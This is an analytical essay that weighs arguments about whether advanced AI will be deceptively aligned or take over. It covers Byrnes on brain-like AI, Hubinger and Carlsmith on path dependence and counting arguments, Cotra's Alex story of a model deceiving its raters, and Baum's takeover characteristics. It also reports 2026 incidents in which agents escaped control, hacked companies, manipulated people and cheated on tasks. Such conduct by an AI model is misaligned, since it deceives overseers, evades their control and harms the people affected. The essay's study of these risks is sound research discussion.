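*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), the first of the argument's two parts, describes how the dangerous AI would arrive. It starts from the claim that language models will never reach superintelligence, no matter how much data, reinforcement learning or software is added. Byrnes does not defend this claim, but he gives an example of what is missing: no AI in 2025 could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. He reasons that since people can do this, some algorithm can too.

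Byrnes thinks most of this algorithm is in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units and learns from scratch. The design must be fairly simple, because it fits in the human genome. The same design let people invent farming, science and rockets without modification. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, but Byrnes guesses that an AI using it will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

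Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system of this kind from scratch, with about a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could build one, and governments that monitored only the giant data centres would miss most of them.

Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to need little further research. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks turning it into a superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. A language model reaches a useful level quickly by copying people, then struggles to go beyond what they know. Brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. By the time it understood as much as a person, it would already be able to go further.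 Byrnes expects this last stage to take two years at most.

*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that this AI would be misaligned by default. Seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream teaches you that queueing leads to ice cream, but it gives you a reason to queue only if you want some. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others and want to fit in. An AI without such drives could understand people perfectly and still treat them as objects to exploit. Its desires would come from a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that produces kindness. Reward functions have gone wrong even in simpler systems, such as a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing.

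The table shows how much of this matters to a reader who rejects the path assumption.

| Step | Dependence on the path assumption | What could still worry a reader who expects language models to get there first |
|---|---|---|
| Language models never reach superintelligence | Part of the assumption | Nothing |
| AI using the brain's algorithm does | Part of the assumption | Language models might discover the algorithm later |
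| It needs little computing power | Complete | Little, unless they do discover it |
| It needs 0 to 30 person-years of further research | Complete | Little, though progress could be fast for other reasons |
| AI that learns from reward is ruthless by default | Partial | A lot, because companies also train language models by reward |

Byrnes explains the last row with a simple picture of how training affects a language model. In human writing, people who act nicely usually go on acting nicely, so a model that imitates the writing mostly does the same. A small part of its nice behaviour would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose. Training on human ratings removes rude and incoherent answers, but it can't separate sincere niceness from insincere niceness because they look identical. If the ratio of sincere to insincere was ten to one before this training, it stays at ten to one. Reinforcement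 learning on tasks with checkable answers then rewards whatever succeeds, including cheating, and Byrnes expects that to lower the ratio. Getting a language model to superintelligence would presumably take much more training of this kind.

In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes estimates how much of a model's ability comes from each source. Suppose an untrained model has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing a task, imitation raises this to 0.1 percent, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90 percent. Measured in bits, where each bit is a doubling of the probability, the contributions are

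log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits and log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits.

One commenter objected that some bits of information matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for doesn't affect whether a model is safe, but a change of goals might take very little information. Byrnes basically agreed. The calculation supports the view that language models get most of their abilities from people, but it gives no upper bound on how much reinforcement learning changes their goals.

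### When evidence carries over

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 3 triples the odds in favour of the first hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

Suppose a reader thinks brain-like AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and then sees that language models behave well. The models may behave well because they imitate people, which brain-like AI wouldn't do. Their good behaviour would then be equally probable, say 80 percent, whether brain-like AI is safe or dangerous. Or the cause may be something all learning systems share, such as the way they respond to correction. Good behaviour in language models might then have a probability of 90 percent if brain-like AI is safe and 30 percent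 if it is dangerous.

If the reader gives the common cause a 20 percent chance, whichever way brain-like AI turns out, then

P(good behaviour|safe) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.82,

P(good behaviour|dangerous) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70.

The likelihood ratio is 0.82 / 0.70 ≈ 1.17, so the chance that brain-like AI is dangerous falls from 50 to about 46 percent. For a reader certain of the common cause, the ratio would be 3 and the chance would fall to 25 percent, while a reader certain that imitation explained everything would leave the chance at 50 percent.

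Most of the disagreement is therefore about that 20 percent. A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* gives one reason to raise that figure. The human brain may not imitate in the way language models do, but developers could add imitation to a brain-like system because it would make early versions work better. The system would then share part of what makes language models behave well. It would probably also improve more gradually than Byrnes expects, with large, inefficient versions appearing more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

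Another reason is that language models and people may have converged on some of the same principles of thinking, as Chandra Sripada suggests in a quote in Neuroskeptic's *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (2026). If so, discoveries about how language models reason may also apply to brain-like AI. This is a weaker reason to expect similar motives, though, because a kind person and a callous one presumably think by the same principles too.

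Byrnes thinks that language models' bad behaviour is more likely to carry over to brain-like AI than their good behaviour. Sydney, the 2023 Bing chatbot, had learned by imitation without any reinforcement learning, and it misbehaved in a very human way. More recent models, trained heavily by reward, are more likely to pursue a high score ruthlessly. If reward causes the ruthlessness, brain-like AI should be even more ruthless.

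Counting only the bad behaviour of today's models as evidence is justified if there is separate evidence that their good and bad behaviour have different causes. Without that, it looks like a double standard. Researchers can look for such evidence by comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the training made models no more deceptive, Byrnes would have much less reason to treat the two kinds of behaviour differently.

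### Do current systems provide any data at all?

Thane Ruthenis takes a more extreme position in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). The classic AI risk arguments are about systems that plan and deceive as well as people do but have different values. Optimists point out that language models show no sign of secret plotting. Ruthenis agrees, and concludes that language models aren't the kind of system the arguments are about. On this view, studying them teaches us little about such systems, just as studying gorillas' brains wouldn't teach us much about how to win a debate with a human philosopher.

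Ruthenis also argues that language models can't plot because they can't plan as people do, and that the same limit will keep them from inventing whole new scientific fields. Developers who remove this limit will also remove what makes the models safe, perhaps without noticing. They might make one small change to the design and go on believing that language models are safe.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that "nearly no data" was an overstatement, because careful experiments on current models could produce a lot of relevant evidence. He also estimated a roughly 15 percent chance that AI could automate research and development while doing all its serious planning in readable text. Ruthenis's argument seems to rule out such a system, which would be very capable but unable to plot in secret. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been the most accurate, but mostly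 stood by it.

Ruthenis expected that developers could make language models 1,000 times larger without turning them into agents, provided they kept the same training method. Developers changed the method, so the forecast no longer applies. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that in May 2026, after companies had turned to training agents, some of OpenAI's agents broke loose inside the company and reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies. The report also describes groups of agents coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

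These events fit Ruthenis's claim that AI systems become more dangerous as they become more capable. They also weaken the claim that data from today's language models reveals little about the AI Ruthenis fears. Systems that make plans and get around restrictions have much more in common with that AI than the chatbots of 2023 did, so studying them should reveal more about it.

### Understanding values and having them

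Many older arguments, like the short one in the opening section, relied on the premise that nobody can write down exactly what people value. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in 2023 that language models count against this premise. GPT-4 could already judge fairly well which outcomes people would approve of, so a machine that needed a description of human values could use a model like it.

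The usual reply is that an AI can understand human values without sharing them. *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (Davis, 2023) presents the dispute as a play between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia. Doomimir says, "The genie knows, but doesn't care," and compares a language model to a captive alien forced to act in a play. The alien could learn to speak her lines perfectly while planning to rebel after the show, so he thinks it would be silly to reassure the director by pointing out that her character is obedient.

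Simplicia answers that the alien had goals of her own before she saw the script, and learned her lines to avoid punishment. A language model starts with no such goals and acquires its habits from the data. Simplicia also mentions a small network that learned addition on a 59-hour clock. After seeing 80 percent of the possible problems, it solved the rest correctly, although countless other rules would have fit the examples. The network had evidently learned the rule its developers wanted. But nobody can check a superintelligence's goals the way people can check an addition problem, which has a single right answer.

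The reply about the genie is correct, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett. Aligning an AI takes at least two steps, describing what people want and making that the AI's goal. Language models have made the first step much easier but have not resolved the second.

The comparison with the alien fits brain-like AI better than it fits language models. Brain-like AI would get its desires from reward, and could learn how people expect it to behave without wanting to behave that way. But its developers could have a language model judge its actions and set the reward. That reward would probably reflect human values better than any they could write by hand. Doomimir objects that a powerful planner would learn to fool the judge, whether a person or a language model. That could happen within two years if Byrnes is right about how fast the change would be, but developers would have time to improve the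 judge if it took decades. Progress in language models could therefore reduce the danger of brain-like AI, even if their good behaviour isn't evidence that brain-like AI would be safe.

### Baum's comparison

Evidence from language models applies directly when the question is about language models themselves. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) checked whether the models of the time had seven characteristics that earlier writers thought an AI might need to take over the world. Baum's simplified formula multiplies a probability based on the first six, which are abilities, by one based on the seventh, dangerous goals. Baum warned that the list might be incomplete and that some items might not be necessary.

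Baum found that language models fell "well short" of what a takeover might require. The table compares the list with events up to November 2026, most of them taken from the account by Yudkowsky and colleagues.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Increasing its own abilities | AI has sped up AI research, by METR's estimate |
| Strategizing | Planning towards distant goals against intelligent opponents | Agents coordinated to cheat and acquire resources |
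| Social manipulation | Getting people to help, knowingly or not | An agent manipulated people in an incident involving Anthropic |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation-state |
| Technology research | Leading the development of technology to defeat people | AI proved major theorems, but hasn't led such a project |
| Economic productivity | Earning resources or making human workers unnecessary | Agents automated software tasks that take people hours |
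| Dangerous goals | Having goals that would lead to a catastrophic takeover | Agents evaded controls, but there is no clear sign of such a goal |

Baum's finding is out of date for hacking and partly out of date for strategizing, manipulation and intelligence amplification. AI systems now do the last three, but haven't sustained them against determined opposition from governments. The gap is still large for technology research and for replacing the human economy. Baum recommended watching these characteristics for changes and considering stronger regulation if warning signs appeared, and by that standard some have.

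### How far have language models come?

Byrnes's first premise is a claim about language models, so we can test it on them directly. In 2025, Byrnes expected them to remain productivity aids, like code editors, rather than become autonomous researchers.

Results in mathematics have since gone well beyond that. Konstantin Kakaes reports in Quanta's *Transformation* that 10,000 autonomous agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open, in September 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for a computer to check. Three months earlier, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) had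 described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians".

How much these results count against Byrnes depends on how much human help the models had and how well the task suited them. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and argues that AI couldn't have done it alone. Mathematics also suits language models unusually well. According to Byrnes, they do best where they can both learn from a large body of human knowledge and check their answers automatically.

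Byrnes also contrasted language models with AlphaZero in July, when discussing earlier AI results in mathematics. AlphaZero went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. He argued that language models absorb what mathematicians already know and add a little, and that mathematicians can understand the new results about as easily as they learn a stranger's name. That comparison is harder to apply to the Riemann proof, which Marcus puts at 250,000 pages. But a long proof doesn't necessarily contain new ideas, and Marcus notes that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from this one about how to do mathematics.

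Everyday programming tests Byrnes's comparison with code editors more directly. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex became able to automate software tasks that take hours during 2025. No code editor can do that, so the comparison already looks wrong.

The broader premise could still be true, though it is less likely than it seemed in 2025. Building a company or a new scientific field takes years, and someone has to decide which tasks are worth doing. Success at tasks that last an afternoon is evidence that models will succeed at such projects, but not proof. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports doubts like Byrnes's from Yann LeCun and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, but finds little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working.

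Byrnes has reworded the premise but kept its substance. In June 2026, Byrnes regretted having said that language models would "plateau". They might keep improving at some things, as chess engines do, Byrnes explained, but would always lack other abilities that matter more. In July, Byrnes still thought they did not have a certain ability to figure things out, "not now and not ever". On December 4, two weeks after the Riemann proof, Byrnes again described the brain's algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs" in *My AGI safety research* (2026).

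### What would make the premise immune to evidence?

Byrnes admits that it is tricky to predict what language models will and won't do based on the ability they lack. That makes it tempting to decide, after each success, that the task didn't need the ability after all. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a similar reaction from a colleague, who said within a week of the Riemann proof that AI still had no genuine creativity, because it had never come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. That might be a reasonable test, but only if the colleague sticks to it when AI passes.

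A flexible definition of "language model" would have the same effect. Byrnes defines the term broadly, to include further training, tools and the software around the model, so a success by today's agents would count against the premise. But if a company added a new kind of memory to a language model and the result reached superintelligence, a defender of the premise could call it a new paradigm and claim to have been right. To prevent this, the defender would have to say beforehand which changes would turn a language model into a different kind of AI.

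Language models might also discover the brain's algorithm themselves. Byrnes doubts they will, and isn't sure it would matter, because the resulting AI would be just as dangerous. That is a fair point about the danger, but the discovery would show that language models can do the kind of research Byrnes expects them never to do.

The claim that brain-like AI will come is even harder to test, since Byrnes allows that it could take more than 25 years. The claim about language models could be tested sooner with Byrnes's own examples, by seeing whether a language model can build a billion-dollar company without human help and whether it can create a branch of mathematics so new that experts need years to learn it. If language models did both by 2030, Byrnes should greatly lower P(path) for brain-like AI. P(D|path) should change much less, because neither achievement would show that anyone knew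 how to write a reward function that produces kindness.

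## Does the order of events in training change how likely a deceptive model is?

Nobody knows yet whether the order of events in a training run makes a deceptive model more or less likely. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, expects a deceptive model whether or not the order matters, but he relies on different premises in each case.

The worry is *deceptive alignment*, in which a misaligned AI behaves well in training because doing so serves its own goals. Byrnes argued that human ratings can't distinguish sincere from insincere niceness. This argument doesn't establish how often training produces insincere niceness, and that frequency strongly affects P(D|path) for language models.

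*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk by Hubinger, borrows a comparison from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child inherits a large business and has to hire someone to run it. Some candidates sincerely want to help, while others want the business for themselves and will act helpful until they control it. Both kinds give the right answers in the interview. A developer who looks only at behaviour in training can't tell the corresponding kinds of model apart either, so Hubinger asks which kind training tends to produce when several would score equally well. Training does have such tendencies in simple cases. For example, a network that learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another could use colour or shape, but it always uses colour.

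### Hubinger's two cases

Training may have high path dependence, where what a model learns early persists, or low path dependence, where similar runs produce essentially the same simple model. Hubinger treated these as ends of a continuum and had some evidence for both. When researchers trained copies of the language model BERT further on the same data, the copies sometimes handled new tasks in completely different ways. In other experiments, networks learning arithmetic performed poorly for a long time, then settled on exactly the right method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

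In both cases, Hubinger assumes that training is demanding enough for the finished model to understand fully what its developers want. The model could then do what they want for one of three reasons, which he illustrates with people who follow the Bible. Jesus shares God's aims. Martin Luther studies the text to find out what God wants. A deceptive model is like Blaise Pascal, who has other interests but obeys to stay out of hell.

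### If early learning lasts

In the high path dependence case, the argument follows a model through training:

1. The model picks up rough goals that usually earn reward. In one video game the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and an AI learned to go right instead of looking for the coin.
2. It learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. It now understands what its developers want better than its rough goals reflect.
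3. Gradient descent can use that understanding to raise the model's score in several ways. Correcting every rough goal takes a long time, and each correction brings a smaller gain than the last. Making the model want "whatever the developers want" requires it to identify that exactly, and it may go wrong like a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. Making the existing goals long-term is a much smaller change. A model that wants coins for ever has a reason to behave perfectly now, so that nobody alters it before it can collect them.
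4. The model then scores equally well whatever its goal is, so training has little reason to change the goal any more.

If a model acquired the right goals before it learned about its training, deception wouldn't raise its score. Hubinger considers that order unlikely because most of the early gains on hard tasks come from understanding the world.

### If only the finished model matters

In the low path dependence case, Hubinger compares finished models and asks which is simplest. Any capable model needs knowledge of the world and a way to plan, so the models differ in their goals. A model that shares its developers' aims has to contain a full description of them, while a deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however short its description, and work out what the developers want as it goes along. The more complicated the developers' aims are, the greater the deceptive model's advantage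 in simplicity.

Deception also takes extra computation, since the model has to keep reasoning from its own goal to the conclusion that it should behave. Hubinger accepts that a preference for fast models would favour honest ones, but doubts that developers could apply one without making their models worse, because the smallest networks that fit their training data tend to do badly on new data.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, weighs these considerations differently. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses 1 percent of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and knows 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up

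0.01 × 10¹² / 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters,

or a millionth of the model. Since an honest model and a deceptive one would both need the concept to understand their developers, a simpler goal saves even less than that. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning costs more, so a direct comparison of finished models would favour honest ones. Deception would then be most likely if a model happened on a bad goal early and got stuck with it. Carlsmith's overall estimate is about 25 percent, for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that knows it is in training and has learned by today's basic methods.

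### Why evidence against one case can leave the other standing

Suppose a reader gives each of Hubinger's cases a 50 percent chance, and thinks deception has a 40 percent chance in either. The overall chance is 40 percent. An argument about the order of learning then persuades the reader to lower the figure for high path dependence to 10 percent. The simplicity argument doesn't mention order, so its 40 percent stays where it was, and the overall chance becomes

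0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%.

The reader then sees experiments that convince them that early differences between training runs nearly always disappear, so they raise the chance of low path dependence to 90 percent. Their chance of deception rises to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 40% = 37 percent. For a reader who agrees with Carlsmith and swaps the 10 and 40 percent figures, the same experiments would lower it from 25 to 13 percent. Evidence that training is stable therefore lowers the estimated chance of deception only for someone who already thinks the simplest successful model is honest.

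Both versions require that playing along protects the model's goals, which Carlsmith doubts. Someone who stacked bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine kept rewiring their brain to make them better at stacking, might end up caring more about bricks than about the charity. Training could likewise keep changing a deceptive model's goals however well it behaved. Those goals would also have to survive until the model, or a successor that shared them, was strong enough to act. Experiments showing that goals drift in this way would count against both versions, because deception would be less attractive to a model.

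### Wheaton's estimate

David Wheaton estimates that the chance of deceptive alignment is below 1 percent because of the order in which models learn. He assumes that developers first train a model to predict text, then use human feedback on diverse tasks to train it to follow directions within ethical limits.

Wheaton argues that a deceptive model needs four things: goals, concern for the distant future, an understanding of what its developers want, and awareness that it is in training. Training on text prediction provides most of this understanding, because human writing is full of instructions and moral judgements. It does little to encourage long-term goals, because the model's score for one word doesn't depend on how well it predicts later ones. When training on human feedback begins, gradient descent only has to direct the model towards ideas it already has.

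Long-term goals are likely to develop later because they are hard to train. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which improves the current score. Slightly longer-term goals would distract the model from its current task without being long-term enough to make deception worthwhile, so training should discourage them.

Hubinger's model has its own goals before it understands its developers, while Wheaton's understands them first. Wheaton's order is plausible for a model that starts with a great deal of human text. It would be much less reassuring about brain-like AI, or about an AI that learned from reward from the beginning. Wheaton also thought a model was unlikely to become aware of its situation while learning to predict text. METR found that recent models can often recognise tests, so finished models have at least some of this awareness, but the finding doesn't show when they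 acquired it.

### Cotra's opposite conclusion from the same training

Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), starts from almost the same kind of training and concludes that an AI takeover is more likely than not. The essay's explicit path assumption is that human feedback on diverse tasks is enough to produce AI that can transform the world. It also assumes that companies race ahead and take only obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra doesn't claim these last two assumptions are true, but uses them to work out what would happen without a special effort.

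In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Alex becomes a creative planner because Magma wants one, and it learns a great deal about the people who rate its work. The raters systematically reward some answers that look good but aren't, so Alex earns the most reward by being honest where they would notice a lie and deceiving them where they wouldn't. Later, thousands of copies of Alex do research that people can no longer follow. Seizing control then becomes the best way for Alex to secure its reward or pursue whatever other goals it has.

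Wheaton and Cotra disagree about what human feedback rewards. Wheaton expects corrections to push a model towards what the developers intended, while Cotra expects them to push it towards whatever the raters approve of, which differs from the developers' intent wherever the raters can be fooled. If Cotra is right, a model that understands the developers early in training can still learn to deceive them, because deception still gets more reward than honesty.

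A small calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose raters give an honest answer 8 points, a flattering falsehood 9 if they believe it, and 0 if they see through it. If they see through it with probability c, lying pays when

9 × (1 − c) > 8,

which means when c is below 1/9, or about 11 percent. Raters who catch a fifth of all falsehoods would therefore make honesty the better policy for a model that lies indiscriminately. But a model that can guess which falsehoods they will miss could still gain by telling only those.

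Cotra expects this to defeat the obvious remedies. *Appendices*, published with the essay, considers having better-informed people check the raters' work, but Alex would then aim to satisfy the best-informed people available. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s with its finest scholars as judges, complete honesty still wouldn't have earned the highest marks. A wider variety of raters and tasks would make Alex less sure what it could get away with, but would also give it practice at working that out.

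The flattery and cheating that developers have since found in their models support Cotra's premise about ratings. They don't show that such a model would seize control, and they aren't necessarily examples of deceptive alignment. Wheaton's estimate explicitly excludes models that just pursue reward, and Alex may be one of those. The takeover Cotra describes could happen even if the estimate is right, so "under 1 percent" isn't an estimate of the total risk from this kind of training.

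### Counting possible models

Many of these arguments rely on a simpler one that counts possible models. Only a few goals would make a model behave well in training for honest reasons, but almost any long-term goal could make it behave well deceptively. More deceptive models than honest ones are possible, so training will probably produce a deceptive one. Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and doesn't endorse it, because training may favour one kind of model even if the other kind is more numerous. Carlsmith relies on a *hazy* version, which concludes only that deception deserves substantial weight until someone finds a reason why training would avoid it.

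Belrose and Pope, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), object that training doesn't draw models at random. They apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw 992 examples. The number of ways to get all the examples right and answer anything at all elsewhere is

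19,999^(100,000,000 − 992).

The network learned to solve problems it hadn't seen, even though almost all of these ways fail on new problems and counting therefore suggests that it should fail too. Networks that fail on new problems are possible, since other researchers deliberately produced some that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason not to. They also reject the idea that a model is a planning engine with a slot for a goal. On their view, a goal is a summary of behaviour, so we should predict behaviour from the training data instead of counting possible goals. They put the chance that deception arises without anyone intending it at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

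Hubinger replied that they should have counted settings of the network's weights. Different settings can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour can usually be produced by more settings. Suppose a network consists of 20 on-off switches. If a simple rule fixes 5 of them, the other 15 can be in any position, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings follow the rule. If memorising the examples fixes 15 switches, only 2⁵ = 32 settings do that. Counting settings therefore predicts that the network will learn the rule, as real networks do.

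This defends the counting argument by turning it into the simplicity argument. Deceptive models are more numerous in this sense only if their goals take less information to specify, and Carlsmith's estimate suggests that the difference is tiny. Hubinger accepts that nobody understands the weights of real networks well enough to do the count properly.

In Carlsmith's reply, a man called Bob eats at a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, Chinese food is a reasonable guess. Learning that he prefers golf to the cinema, although the city has far more cinemas, shouldn't change that guess much. Similarly, the fact that training avoids memorisation is evidence about deception only if the same cause makes it avoid both. Belrose and Pope do suggest such a cause. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes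 little when the input changes slightly, whereas a deceptive model would have to change its behaviour completely on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is some evidence for honesty, but hardly enough to put the chance of deception at 0.1 percent.

The result of any count also depends on how we describe the possibilities. *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. The chance is therefore undefined until we specify how to choose the line. The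 post still treats counting as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train AI.

A counting argument seems to give a reason not to assume without argument that a model will be honest, but it can't supply a figure such as 25 or 90 percent. Even if Belrose and Pope refuted the counting argument completely, that would not refute Hubinger's step-by-step account of early goals. Carlsmith made this point in reply to them, noting that their essay dealt only with arguments that ignore the path training takes.

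### What repeated training runs show

Researchers can test path dependence by training the same model several times with a different *seed*, the number that determines its random initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. *PolyPythias* (2025) describes the largest such experiment on language models. It added nine new runs to the existing one at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for 50 runs in total. In most runs, models of the same size performed similarly and went through similar stages of training, but a few runs were outliers.

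Other researchers have since used these models to separate the two effects of a seed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies a stage of training in which 160-million-parameter models do worse than chance on a task involving a repeated name. All nine runs it examines went through this dip, but its depth varied.

| What differed between the runs | Accuracy at the lowest point, in three runs |
|---|---|
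| Random seed | 14.7%, 25.3%, 30.7% |
| Order of the data only | 19.3%, 30.7%, 36.3% |
| Initial weights only | 27.3%, 29.0%, 35.7% |

Replacing the second appearance of the name with a different name moved the models towards the right answer in every run, so the dip probably had the same cause each time. Results varied more with data order than with initial weights, though three runs of each are too few to rely on. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. It finds broadly the same pattern across seeds, with perhaps slightly more variation from data order here too. One run of a 410-million-parameter model developed quite differently, apparently because its training had failed.

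Training runs that follow the same general course can still produce slightly different models. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on identical data and changed only the initial weights or only the order of the data. Either change made the models' writing different enough to tell them apart. The influence of the initial weights was strong at first and faded as training went on.

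Model size may matter too. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-word predictions differed between models trained with different seeds. The predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. If that trend continues, today's far larger models should depend less on their seeds, which would favour Hubinger's low path dependence case. But the largest model in the study had only 410 million parameters, so the trend may not hold for leading models.

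These experiments are fairly good evidence that chance events rarely change the general course of text prediction in small models. None of them measured deception, and models this small could hardly plan to deceive anyone. Ten runs at each size could also miss an uncommon result. If one run in twenty produced a deceptive model, ten runs would include no deceptive model about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

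They also cover only the text-prediction stage, while Wheaton and Cotra disagree about what happens afterwards. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) repeated the later training with three different seeds, keeping everything else the same, to find out how much chance affects a model's cognitive biases. The same design could help here if someone applied it to reinforcement learning and measured how often the resulting models deceive people.

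Even then, agreement between seeds wouldn't show that order is unimportant. Carlsmith splits path dependence into several questions, including whether a different random start would change the result and whether it matters that training has to build a model step by step. Evolution also has to work step by step, which may be why animals don't have wheels. Rerunning evolution many times might never produce a wheel, so the outcome would look stable even though the path determined it. Likewise, if every seed leads a model to form rough goals before it understands its developers, all the runs could end in the same deceptive model *because* of that order.

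Researchers could test whether order matters by changing it deliberately. Shuffling the data isn't enough, because models still learn easy things before hard ones. Researchers could, for example, train one group of models to pursue long-term goals before teaching them what their developers want, and train another group on the same material in the reverse order. They could then give each model what looks like a safe opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects this kind of trap to catch early deceptive models, but not cleverer ones. If Wheaton is right about order, the first group should misbehave much more often, whereas if training has low path dependence, the two groups should behave alike.

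## Is the path still open to choice?

People can probably still influence how developers train AI and how fast it improves, but replacing language models with a different kind of AI would be much harder. If people can choose the path, an argument that assumes a particular path is advice as well as a forecast, and people who follow that advice may make the assumption false.

In the three-path example, brain-like AI had a 25 percent chance of coming first and carried a 50 percent risk, and overall risk was 21.5 percent. Suppose the argument about its dangers persuades governments and investors to avoid it, so that its probability falls to 5 percent and language-model agents gain the other 20 points. Overall risk becomes

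0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 50% + 0.15 × 20% = 13.5%.

If brain-like AI never arrives, critics could call the warning a false alarm, even if the warning was the reason. A warning can also encourage people to build brain-like AI by telling them it would be cheap and extremely powerful. A reassuring argument can help make its own assumption true, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini hoped when they called on developers to favour language agents.

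An estimate of P(path) therefore needs to specify what it assumes about how people will respond to the warning. "25 percent if nobody acts on the warning" and "25 percent, allowing for what people will do about the warning" are different forecasts. How much the two kinds of forecast differ for a given path depends on how much choice people still have.

### How early choices become locked in

Paul David's 1985 paper *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* explained how typists could get stuck with an inferior keyboard layout. By the 1890s, manufacturers could cheaply build a machine with any layout, but typists who knew QWERTY would have had to retrain to use another, so manufacturers kept building QWERTY machines. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists switched to August Dvorak's rival layout and became so much faster that their retraining paid for itself within ten days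 of full-time work.

The Pólya urn is a simple model of how chance can settle such a contest. It starts with one ball of each colour and gains another of whichever colour is drawn. Each draw is like a customer copying the choice of a random earlier customer.

Take any particular order of n draws with k reds and n − k blues. To get its probability, we multiply the chances of the individual draws. The numerators for the red draws are 1, 2, and so on up to k, and those for the blue draws are 1, 2, and so on up to n − k. The denominators run from 2 to n + 1, because the urn gains a ball each time. Writing n! for 1 × 2 × … × n, the probability of that order is k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!, and there are n! / (k!(n − k)!) such orders. The chance of exactly k reds is therefore

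n! / (k!(n − k)!) × k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)! = 1 / (n + 1),

whatever k is. After 99 draws, for example, every number of reds from 0 to 99 has a 1 percent chance.

In the long run the urn settles at some share of red, and before the first draw every share is equally likely. The first few draws influence the result most. If the first ball drawn is red, the expected long-run share of red rises from 50 to 67 percent, and the chance of a long-run red majority rises to 75 percent. Once the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, another red draw raises the expected share by only half a percentage point.

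The economist Brian Arthur described a stronger kind of lock-in in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and technology B is worth 4, but B improves faster as more people use it. With 100 users each, A would be worth 20 and B 34. The first user sensibly chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second user, who also chooses it, and so on. Nobody ever chooses B, although nearly everyone would have been better off if the early users had chosen it.

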